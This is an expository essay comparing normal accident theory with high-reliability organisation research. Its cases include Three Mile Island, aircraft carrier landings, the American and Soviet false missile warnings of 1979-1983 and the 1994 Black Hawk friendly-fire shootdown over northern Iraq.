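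Hopkins has the stronger argument about Three Mile Island. More than a year before the accident, Dunn's memo identified the mistake, described the likely damage and proposed a rule to prevent it. The organisation failed to send out that rule, so the accident cannot show what happens when everyone tries hard. Perrow remains persuasive on why the crew couldn't see what was happening, and his theory may still be right about combinations of faults that no memo has described.

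### Trying to test the theory

Perrow admitted in *Normal Accidents* that he had placed systems in the table by his own judgement, because there was no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling. This makes the theory hard to refute. An accident at a complex, tightly coupled plant supports the theory, but 30 years of safe operation don't count against it, because the accident may still be to come or the plant may be less complex than it looked.

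American commercial reactors have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core melting. By a rough calculation, if meltdowns happened at random an average of once every 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be about 2%. At once every 10,000, it would be about 67%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate but almost none against the lower one. Perrow's theory is that accidents are inevitable, but it doesn't include a rate, so the record can't settle whether he was right.

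Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Normal Accident Theory versus High Reliability Theory*, also argue that both theories are unfalsifiable. They say the two sides seem to disagree partly because they look at accidents at different points in time, but that settling this would not make either theory falsifiable. They propose to repair Perrow's theory by treating organisations as open systems, which exchange people, information and pressures with their surroundings and so change over time. A plant's position in the table could therefore change too. The title of Perrow's reply, *What's Needed Is Application, Not Reconciliation*, summarises his position fairly well.

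The best-known attempt to test the theory with numbers is Wolf's *Operationalizing and Testing Normal Accident Theory in Petrochemical Plants and Refineries* (2001). Refineries suit this test because they are all tightly coupled and do similar work, but differ greatly in complexity. Wolf built a complexity index for a few dozen American refineries and compared it with the number of hazardous releases each had reported over several years. The more complex refineries reported more releases, as Perrow's theory predicts. Wolf and Sampson (2007) later reported evidence that complexity and coupling interact, which is closer to what Perrow claimed.

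These results are encouraging for Perrow, but a count of releases is an awkward measure of system accidents. If one refinery has 10 processing units and another has 30, and each unit leaks once a year independently, the larger refinery will report three times as many releases without any unexpected interaction. A stricter test would be whether releases rise faster than the number of units, and whether investigators found several interacting failures behind them. Most reported releases are small leaks, and Perrow would attribute many of those to a single failed component.

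Other researchers have applied the theory to armed forces, which have fewer accidents to count but often keep better records of who knew what. The political scientist Scott Sagan used it to study the safety of nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, has argued that the way militaries buy and develop software explains some of their accidents better than the theory does.

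## Aircraft carriers and nuclear warning centres: many people, dangerous work and few disasters

An aircraft carrier's flight deck is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, so on Perrow's theory it will have accidents however hard its crew tries to avoid them. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began the Berkeley research on high-reliability organisations in 1984. La Porte had been a Marine Corps pilot, and according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, he arranged fieldwork for the team on two US Navy carriers. Their work is still the best-known argument that more people can make a dangerous operation safer.

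### On the flight deck

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that nobody on or off an aircraft carrier knew every task needed to fly its aircraft safely. The crew were young and mostly inexperienced. Half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months. A carrier houses about 6,000 people, according to *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research.

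The researchers thought constant crew turnover had safety benefits as well as risks. Almost everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another, so people kept having to explain why they did things a certain way. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, carried practical knowledge from ship to ship, and young officers who outranked them had to learn from them. Lost practice made operations visibly riskier on one carrier, which had two weeks cut from its preparation to save money and had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise.

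The checks are most elaborate when an aircraft lands. A hook on the aircraft catches one of the cables stretched across the deck, and an arresting-gear engine below absorbs the pull. Separate teams set the four engines by hand for each aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can make the cable pull the hook out, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. Staff in two other places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners let most of the talk go by but react almost instantly when something doesn't fit.

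By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Even with no failures in a million settings, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in a million. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had six or seven serious errors in 20 years, and from this Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about 1 in a million.

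It's hard to tell how much of the ship's record is due to the listeners, because nobody recorded the wrong settings that were corrected in time. If the teams got 1 setting in 1,000 wrong, the listeners must have missed only 1 in 1,000 of those errors, which would be extraordinary. If the teams got 1 in 100,000 wrong, the listeners could have missed 1 in 10 and the record would have been the same. The four teams work in different compartments, so they can all go wrong together only if the tower gives them the wrong information, and the tower has further checks of its own.

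The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations authority often moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Officers from different units plan the next day's flying mostly by arguing it out, and a superior decides only when they can't agree. On deck, even the most junior sailor has a duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a serious problem, without asking anyone first. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish sailors for being wrong, and they often publicly praise those who were right.

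The rule works partly because a needless stop usually does little harm, since the aircraft can circle and try again. It would be much less suitable where stopping was itself dangerous.

The *Enterprise* did less well at navigation. It ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues thought that a difficult exercise combining parts of two usually separate ones might have contributed. Officers on the navigation bridge followed more formal rules, and Roberts believed that the bridge would also benefit from letting juniors call a halt. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies looked at parts of organisations that did not necessarily represent the whole.

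### Naval accident rates since the 1950s

Naval flying has become far safer. In 1956 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 574 aircraft and 406 people, according to *Aviation3750*, a 2006 magazine supplement from the Naval Safety Center. The Navy now focuses on Class A mishaps, the most serious kind, involving a death, a permanent total disability or damage above a set cost. That threshold has risen, and the later figures leave out the Marine Corps, so the rows in the table are only roughly comparable.

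| Period | Mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 33.48 | Naval aviation, including Marines |
| 2006, to October | 1.83 | Naval aviation, including Marines |
| Fiscal year 2013 | 0.48 | Navy, crewed aircraft |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1.46 | Navy, crewed aircraft |
| Fiscal year 2026, to 25 August | 1.36 | Navy, crewed aircraft |

The 2013 figure comes from Navy Times' *Navy safety boss grapples with 14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015), which drew on official summaries. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from the Naval Safety Command (2026). The 2013 rate was the Navy's best on record, but it was based on only four mishaps, and there were 14 the next year. Numbers this small can change a lot by chance, so the Naval Safety Command's ten-year average of 1.00 is a better guide to recent performance.

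These figures can't show that the way crews work together makes carriers safe, partly because much naval flying takes place from land. Of the Navy's 11 crewed flight mishaps in fiscal 2025, seven happened at or near named places in the United States, according to the Naval Safety Command's *Mishap Stats FY25* (2025). The count also depends on how the Navy classifies losses. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that the Navy left out a fighter that went overboard from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* because it classed the aircraft as a combat loss.

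Better equipment probably explains much of the long decline. The Naval Safety Center credits standard procedures, a lens that guides pilots in to land, and the angled deck, among other changes. On an old straight deck, a pilot who missed the cables headed for the aircraft parked at the front. An angled deck lets the pilot take off again, which adds some of the slack that a tightly coupled system lacks. Human error contributes to about 80% of mishaps now, as it did in 1956, so the rate of mishaps involving human error must have fallen about as steeply as the rest. Flying also became safer elsewhere, and the Class A rate for all American forces fell from about 4.3 in 1975 to 1.5 in 1995, according to *Military Aircraft Safety*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

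### What high-reliability research claims

In 1990 Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if, on tens of thousands of occasions, it could have failed with catastrophic results but did not. A carrier easily meets this test, but we can't tell from that whether its next failure will be a disaster.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, of the University of Michigan, later turned the research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They say that highly reliable organisations treat small failures as warnings and distrust simple explanations. These organisations also pay close attention to the work as it happens, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank, as when a sailor stops a landing.

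The evidence behind this advice is thin. The Berkeley group began with the Navy's carriers, air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. They chose all three because they were successful, which makes it hard to know what caused the success. A refinery that later exploded might also have had respected, experienced staff and frequent drills, but no researcher was there to record them. A fairer test would be to choose a group of similar plants in advance, record their practices and then see which had accidents.

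Carriers also have advantages that few organisations can copy. Rochlin and colleagues thought the Navy's performance depended on keeping experienced chiefs and giving ships enough time at sea, both of which are expensive. Crews also get constant practice. They set the arresting gear up to 1,000 times on a busy day, and can see within seconds if a setting is badly wrong. An officer who approves air strikes may make far fewer decisions and wait weeks to learn whether one was right, if anyone ever finds out.

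The researchers saw the carriers in peacetime, and they accepted that a navy at war has to take risks it would otherwise refuse. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), who criticise both Perrow's school and the high-reliability school, add that reliability and safety are different. For example, a headquarters could process every strike request promptly and according to procedure and still hit the wrong building.

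### How the American warning system worked in 1979

Missile warning crews get little of the quick feedback that carrier crews get, because no warning crew has ever seen the attack it is there to detect. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, ran the American warning centre. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars detected the missiles themselves. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains that the designers wanted two kinds of evidence that relied on different physics.

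NORAD analysed all the data and sent its results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's, a backup to the Pentagon's, and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to all four posts, so officers outside NORAD could compare its results with the original signals. They had little time to do this, because a land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine could take much less.

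When something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a conference by phone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a second conference brought in more senior people. A third conference would have included the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the posts held 147 first-stage conferences about possible threats, roughly two a week, and 3,703 routine ones. Only four cases reached the second stage, and as of the senators' report in October 1980, none had ever reached the third.

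### November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the command posts showed a mass Soviet attack. GAO found that test data had entered the live warning system by mistake. The pattern looked believable because the data simulated an attack. The displays at the different posts matched because they all showed output from the same NORAD computer, which made this a common-cause failure.

NORAD staff checked with the radar sites and satellites, which were separate from that computer, and neither had detected any missiles. The staff took three minutes to recognise the error, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. Scott Sagan writes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the whole alert lasted six minutes, during which fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president.

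The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* adds that a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and that he was about to phone President Carter when the warning proved false. Sagan writes that the alert began at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, which is hard to reconcile with a call in the middle of the night, so Brzezinski may have been remembering another alarm.

Officers saw within minutes that the warning was false, but NORAD (1980) spent about four months on tests and analysis to establish how it had happened. There was also a latent condition behind it. In September 1979 the Air Force had accepted a new NORAD computer system that GAO considered deficient, after failing to act on the auditors' warnings. NORAD later opened a separate test centre so that staff could test changes away from the live system.

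The next false warnings came from a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that assembled these messages, and it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

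The first fault, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to the president. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines.

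Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had rejected the data within minutes, for three reasons. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the screens at different posts showed different data. The second and third reasons depended on the fault being so random. The test data of 1979 had looked like an attack and had reached every screen, so the only evidence against it was that the sensors had detected nothing.

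The Pentagon's duty officer called a second-stage conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack, but this escalated the response. Under the rules, calling such a conference also meant preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. The incident lasted about half an hour.

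NORAD then ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and SAC again sent its crews to their bombers. Engineers had changed the software to recognise a repeat of the error, but it did not identify this one immediately. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the test message and gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings. SAC's duty officer had previously been told to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack, but was now told to compare NORAD's results with the direct signals in most circumstances. This was probably the most useful change for the people involved, because it made them look at separate evidence before acting. The false warnings did not stop altogether, as GAO (1985) told Congress.

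Hart and Goldwater concluded that the equipment had failed, that people had corrected it, and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. They also asked whether the same crews would have recognised a real attack if a burst of bad data had come first. The evidence has a serious gap here, because the crews were used to dismissing false alarms but had no practice at confirming a real one. A crew that dismissed every alarm would have had the same perfect record.

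### The Soviet warning of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow. Its computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket motors.

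Petrov had much less evidence than the Americans. Soviet radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so the lack of radar detections in the first few minutes proved nothing. He doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and because the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. In later interviews he put his confidence at about 50%. He also said he was sure only after some 23 minutes, when no missiles had arrived.

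Much of this account comes mainly from Petrov's own recollections, which became public only in the 1990s. He could not have launched anything himself, and nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. He had trained as an engineer, and he believed that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the warning on as real. If he was right, the safeguard depended on who was on duty.

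### Sagan's test of the two schools

Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's theory with high-reliability research. He chose a setting that should have favoured the high-reliability school, since the forces in charge of the weapons had plenty of money, strict discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents. If dangerous near misses were common even there, that would support Perrow's theory.

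Sagan found many such events. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was later found to be a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove on to the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that organisations learned less from such events than they should have, because units had reasons to protect their reputations and play down mistakes. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

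Much of his argument concerns redundancy, the use of backups and extra checks. He developed it further in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which gives three ways a backup can make things worse.

The first is common-cause failure, including cases where the backup itself causes the damage. Sagan uses the example of adding engines to an aircraft. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the aircraft needs only one working engine, and each engine has a 10% chance of stopping and a 0.5% chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 10.5%. It falls to 2.0% with two and 1.6% with three, but rises to 2.0% with four and 2.5% with five, because each engine after the third adds more danger than it removes.

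Something similar happened in Greenland. SAC kept a bomber flying near the warning radar at Thule so that, if it lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on board. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. If it had hit the base, SAC could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as it expected to in an attack.

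The second problem is that people leave the job to others. A dozen listeners on a carrier could each assume that the other eleven are paying attention, much as the supervisors in Swain and Guttmann's handbook seldom check a simple instruction. Rochlin and colleagues saw no sign of this on the flight deck, perhaps because the crew was well practised and could see the consequences, but the researchers did not measure how closely each person listened.

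Third, a backup encourages people to take more risk. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA managers accepted damage to the main seals in its booster rockets partly because each joint had a second seal. This extra risk can cancel the backup's entire benefit. If an extra check halves the danger of each bad-weather landing, but the captain then orders twice as many, the expected number of accidents stays the same.

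### The high-reliability school's reply

La Porte answered Sagan in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He said his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident, or that the habits they described were enough to guarantee safety. They had described how a few organisations performed so well, and they thought that performance was difficult and expensive to keep up. La Porte also objected to Sagan's treating the two bodies of work as rivals and thought they could complement each other.

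The reply is fair about what the group had claimed. The 1987 article calls its conclusions preliminary and estimates a rate of serious error, so it does not describe a perfect organisation. But the reply makes the research less useful to someone running a control room. If the habits help but are not sufficient, managers need to know when the habits will fail, and managers can't learn that from a study of three successes.

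Both schools can cite the same near misses as evidence, since each near miss shows that something went wrong and that something stopped it. The cases differ in whether disaster was averted by design or by luck. In June 1980, officers could check NORAD's figures because the designers had connected the sensors directly to the command posts for that purpose. At Thule, only luck decided where the bomber came down. Petrov's case falls in between, because the Soviet system relied on a duty officer to judge the alarm but gave him no independent evidence until after he had decided.

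## The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994: everyone had a part and nobody had control

By April 1994, crews in the American-led air operation over northern Iraq had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident, the kind of record that high-reliability researchers look for. On 14 April, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* ranks it as the deadliest friendly fire incident involving US military aircraft since the end of the Cold War.

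An Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses and reported six weeks later. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviewed the board's work and corrected parts of it. Scott Snook, an Army officer wounded by friendly fire in Grenada in 1983, used the official evidence in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to try to explain how well-trained people with good equipment could have caused the shootdown.

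### Ten minutes over northern Iraq

Operation Provide Comfort began in April 1991 to protect Kurds after a failed revolt against the Iraqi government. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel and Iraqi troops from a smaller security zone inside it. A combined headquarters at Incirlik air base in Turkey oversaw an air staff, which ran the fighters, and the Army's Military Coordination Center, which dealt with Kurdish leaders and the Iraqi military. Black Hawks carried the Center's people around the zone. The crew of an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) radar aircraft, flying just to the north, directed coalition aircraft and identified unknown ones.

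That morning the Black Hawks told the AWACS they were entering the zone and landed at Zakhu, a town just inside it. Half an hour later they left for Irbil, much deeper in Iraq. Their passengers included the Center's commander and his successor, according to Wikipedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

The F-15s' job was to enter the zone first each day and check it for hostile aircraft. In Snook's timeline, they crossed the border at 10:20 and picked up a slow, low contact on radar two minutes later. They queried its transponder with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which helps decide whether an aircraft is friendly, and got no steady reply. They reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, a controller told them he had nothing there. The second time, a controller confirmed a radar return at that spot but did not mention friendly helicopters. Each pilot then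 flew past once to look. The lead pilot decided the helicopters were Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew, and at about 10:30 each pilot fired one missile.

### The fighter pilots

Captain Eric Wickson led the pair. His wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, was also his squadron commander. Wickson might have expected May to correct him while May, as wingman, followed Wickson's lead.

Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that Wickson and May's morning briefing covered Iraqi aircraft, missile sites and even politics in Rwanda, but no one mentioned the helicopters. The rules barred coalition aircraft from entering the zone before the fighters had swept it. Headquarters had exempted the helicopters because they flew to Zakhu so often, but had not told the fighter pilots. As far as Wickson and May knew, any aircraft already in the zone did not belong to the coalition.

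Wickson looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds, and May for two or three seconds from farther away. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents* (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002) points out that the pilots had trained on photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground. None showed the extra fuel tanks that these helicopters carried on stub wings, much as a Hind carries weapons. Wickson later told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, and had assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He asked May to confirm the identification. May answered "tally two", meaning that he could see two helicopters, and the board concluded that Wickson took this as agreement that they were Hinds. A later investigator thought Wickson had probably announced the attack before May replied, which would mean the reply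 came too late to affect his decision.

The pilots also did not report the intercept to the airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS who could stop an engagement. The airspace order required them to do so for any unidentified aircraft. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from an officer in that post to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. The air staff's director of operations then told the F-15 squadron's representative that the airborne command element had final authority. GAO could not establish whether May was at that meeting, though officials said that fighter crews knew the story well.

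The headquarters commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, thought the F-15 pilots hurried partly because of rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only fighter kill. Two F-16s would enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The helicopters posed no threat that required the F-15s to act quickly. By one official's estimate, the F-15s could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them.

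### The AWACS crew

The AWACS had one controller for aircraft flying to and from the zone and another for aircraft inside it. The en-route controller knew the Black Hawks had left Zakhu. Their pilots had told him they were bound for "Lima", a code name he did not recognise and did not look up, and he assumed they would stay near the border. AWACS crews normally left helicopters with the en-route controller, so he never handed them over. The zone controller, who was responsible for the F-15s, did not know the helicopters were there.

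Mountains then hid the helicopters from the radar, and the "H" that marked them disappeared from the crew's screens. Before that, the surveillance officer had noticed the symbol drifting free and put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. He later explained that commanders on the ground saw the same display, and that the crew did not want to show them a position it was unsure of. The crew meant to be accurate, but an empty screen can make people think nobody is there, when the crew knew only that it had lost track of the helicopters.

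About seven minutes before the shootdown, the AWACS began to receive the helicopters' transponder replies again. The replies were intermittent for about three minutes, then steady for two. In the final two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen to tell apart. The board found no sign that anyone had recognised the replies.

Surveillance staff later said they were responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel. The controllers thought surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported the controllers. The officer serving as airborne command element heard the fighter pilots discussing the intercept, but he was weighing the risk of an Iraqi trap and expected them to ask before firing.

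It was the crew's first day flying together. They had done only one of the two required simulator sessions. Some members missed that session, and its list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. The mission crew commander had flown only once in three months and was not currently qualified. Two experienced staff were aboard to guide the newcomers, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was in the rest area, where he read a book and napped.

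### The helicopter crews

The Black Hawk crews had reported their movements to the AWACS and could reasonably expect its controllers to tell the fighters. They left their transponders on code 42, the code for use outside the zone, when they should have switched to 52. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had ever corrected them.

The Black Hawks also stayed on the en-route radio frequency, so they could not hear the F-15s talking about them. Pilkington said his staff had described this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The F-15s could have switched to an ordinary mode, and the airspace order required them to do so for several other types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not on the list.

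Helicopter pilots had complained in October 1993 that fighters kept locking their radar on to them, according to a book by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims, which Leveson and colleagues cite. The pilots asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but got new radios only after the shootdown.

### The combined headquarters

The daily flight schedule gave times for the fighters but listed the helicopters "as required", because their missions changed at short notice. The Center's weekly plans were too vague to supply the missing times. Its daily updates arrived too late for the next schedule, and there was no procedure for passing them to the air staff. According to *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, headquarters staff learned of this flight by phone the night before and apparently did not pass the news on.

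Pilkington thought the coordination was working, and he had some first-hand evidence. He had flown as a passenger in the Black Hawks and believed the AWACS was tracking them. He also flew F-16s, saw helicopter flights in that squadron's briefings, and assumed other squadrons had the same information. But the F-16 squadron was the only one whose leader had made a special effort to get it, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 pilots flew no such missions, and their leader had not asked for it.

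Headquarters also overestimated how well crews knew the rules of engagement. Briefings had simplified the rules, and some pilots no longer knew that they had to consider defectors or aircraft in distress before firing. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement* notes that Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall believed before the shootdown that no special training was necessary.

### Why nothing had gone wrong for three years

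| Mismatch | On 14 April | Why it had seemed harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder codes | Helicopters on 42, fighters on 52 | Other transponder modes could still identify the helicopters, and crews reported to the AWACS by voice |
| Radios | Different frequencies and equipment | The AWACS could talk to both |
| Flight schedule | No helicopter times | The AWACS could relay them on the day |
| Handover | The zone controller never took over the helicopters | They usually stayed close to the border for a short time |

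Three of the four reasons depended on the AWACS crew, so the arrangement was vulnerable to a common-cause failure. When the crew lost track of the helicopters, the backups for the codes, the radios and the schedule failed together.

The relay may also have been less reliable than it looked. The board's president wrote, in an opinion that GAO reprinted, that helicopter information normally reached other aircraft only through the AWACS, and that AWACS crews did not routinely monitor the helicopters or pass such information on. If he was right on both points, on many days nobody told the fighters about the helicopters, and the operation was safe mainly because F-15s and helicopters seldom met. Three safe years were weak evidence that the relay worked, since an operation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each day has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 days without one.

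The wrong code, which many people blamed first, may have made no difference. The board's president concluded that it had stopped the F-15s from getting a reply in the basic mode. But a later Air Force analysis, which GAO accepted, found that with some of the settings Wickson described, his equipment should have displayed a reply whatever the code. The encrypted mode, which used a separate code, had given him a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing, and nobody has established why.

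### Practical drift

Snook explains the buildup of such gaps as practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure through steps that each make sense locally. He describes four stages, which differ in how closely units rely on one another and in whether people follow the common rules or the needs of their own task.

In the first stage, the *designed* organisation, planners imagine the worst case, in which everyone's actions affect everyone else, and write strict rules for it. In the second stage, *engineered*, the operation starts and people follow those rules. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so the rules seem excessive. In the third stage, *applied*, each unit adapts its practice to its own work. For example, an AWACS crew leaves helicopters with the en-route controller because two handovers for a few minutes' flight inside the border are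 a waste of effort. New crews learn this as the normal way to do the job.

The organisation reaches the *failed* stage when an unusual day makes the units depend on one another again. Each unit then follows its own local practice but expects the others to follow the original rules. For example, the F-15 pilots trusted the rule that nobody could enter before them, while the helicopter crews were using an exemption from it.

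Snook also argues that sharing responsibility weakened it. He draws on psychologists' experiments in which people were slower to help a stranger when others were present. Sagan later raised the same problem about backups. Four officers aboard the AWACS had access to the helicopters' replies, and each could assume another was dealing with them. This account fits the surveillance officer's unanswered arrow well, but it fits the seven minutes of replies less well, because people can leave a problem to someone else only if they have noticed it, and the board found no evidence that anyone had.

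The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that each safe flight made NASA staff more willing to treat damaged booster seals as normal. The engineers knew about the damage and discussed it at length, whereas the units in Snook's account drifted apart largely without seeing what the others were doing.

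### Leveson's analysis of the same accident

Leveson and colleagues used the shootdown to try out a new accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It builds on Leveson's view of accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints, and treats an organisation as a set of controllers stacked in levels, from the pilots up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. To keep the level below within safe limits, each controller needs a way to act, an accurate picture of what is happening, and feedback to keep that picture up to date.

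The pilots had to know who was in the zone before firing, but nobody had told them about the helicopters. The AWACS crew had to prevent misidentification, but their duties overlapped and their feedback faded in the mountains. At headquarters, Pilkington was the first person up the chain with authority over both the fighters' commanders and the helicopters', but he had no routine audit of what his units were doing. Leveson and colleagues add that the Army and Air Force had updated their equipment and procedures separately, so parts that once fitted together no longer did.

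Snook and Leveson and colleagues disagree about why the en-route controller did not hand the helicopters over to the zone controller. A broken terminal had moved one of the two controllers from his usual seat, and Snook thinks this prevented informal talk that might have alerted the zone controller. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews left helicopters with the en-route controller even when the two controllers sat side by side. Their case is stronger, because informal talk is not a dependable safeguard.

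The accounts also lead to different remedies. If drift is the main problem, as in Snook's account, another rule may do little, because crews will adapt that one too, and very strict rules made after an accident can start the cycle again. The people in charge would do better to watch what each unit does, drop rules that nobody needs, and bring units together often enough to learn one another's habits. Leveson's account calls for writing the missing handover procedure, making one controller responsible for every aircraft in the zone, and sending compliance reports to a person with authority over both services. Both accounts support monitoring, but they differ most over adding a rule. Leveson sees a new rule as supplying control that was missing, while Snook also expects crews to drift from it.

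### Who was disciplined and what changed

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Pilkington and a senior AWACS supervisor lost their posts. The military investigated 14 officers. A court-martial tried only one of them, Captain Jim Wang, the AWACS senior director, and acquitted him. One officer received a reprimand as a formal punishment short of trial, nine received administrative letters of varying severity, and three faced no action. An inquiry officer had charged May with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, but the Air Force dropped the charges.

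Families of the dead objected, and the House Committee on National Security held a hearing in August 1995. Within days, the Air Force's chief of staff announced further penalties, barring both pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years. GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the legal process, but the Defense Department would not let it interview the officers who had made the decisions.

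European Command and Pilkington's headquarters began making changes the next day. They added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule, tightened the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters and fitted the Black Hawks with radios that could reach the fighters. Crews painted white stripes on the rotor blades. Before entering the zone, every aircraft now had to confirm by voice that its encrypted transponder worked. These fixes came quickly and few needed much money or new technology, which suggests that most of the gaps had persisted because nobody had the job of closing them.

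Slower reforms dealt with the conditions that had led to the gaps. Pilkington had asked more than once for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but his superiors had said they could not spare one. After the shootdown they found one, and an air staff official said the appointment "paid big dividends". The Air Force retrained and recertified all its AWACS crews, and by August 1996 it had increased the number of crews from 28 to 40. One team of experts alone made about 140 recommendations. American forces still sometimes misidentify their own aircraft, as the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg did in 2024.

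### How much of it was drift

Some of the evidence does show gradual change. The helicopter unit had sent nobody to the air staff's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. Crews' understanding of the rules of engagement had become simpler with repetition. The air staff had called a safety meeting in late February or early March 1994 after several close calls and unsafe take-offs, which suggests that discipline had also slipped.

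Other gaps seem to have been there from the start. Leveson and colleagues found that nobody had written a procedure for AWACS crews to handle helicopters in the zone. Crews can't drift from a rule that never existed, so the missing handover, often given as the clearest example of drift, was at least partly improvisation. Leveson and colleagues say only that the practice had "probably" evolved over time. Leaving Black Hawks off the radio list looks like a drafting failure. The helicopters were officially exempt from the fighter sweep, so using the exemption broke no rule.

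After the mission changed in September 1991, headquarters abolished the post that coordinated the Center with the air staff, created no replacement and left the operations plan unchanged. This important gap fits neither description neatly, but it came from a single decision by people with authority, which makes it much closer to one of Reason's latent conditions than to a gradual drift in practice.

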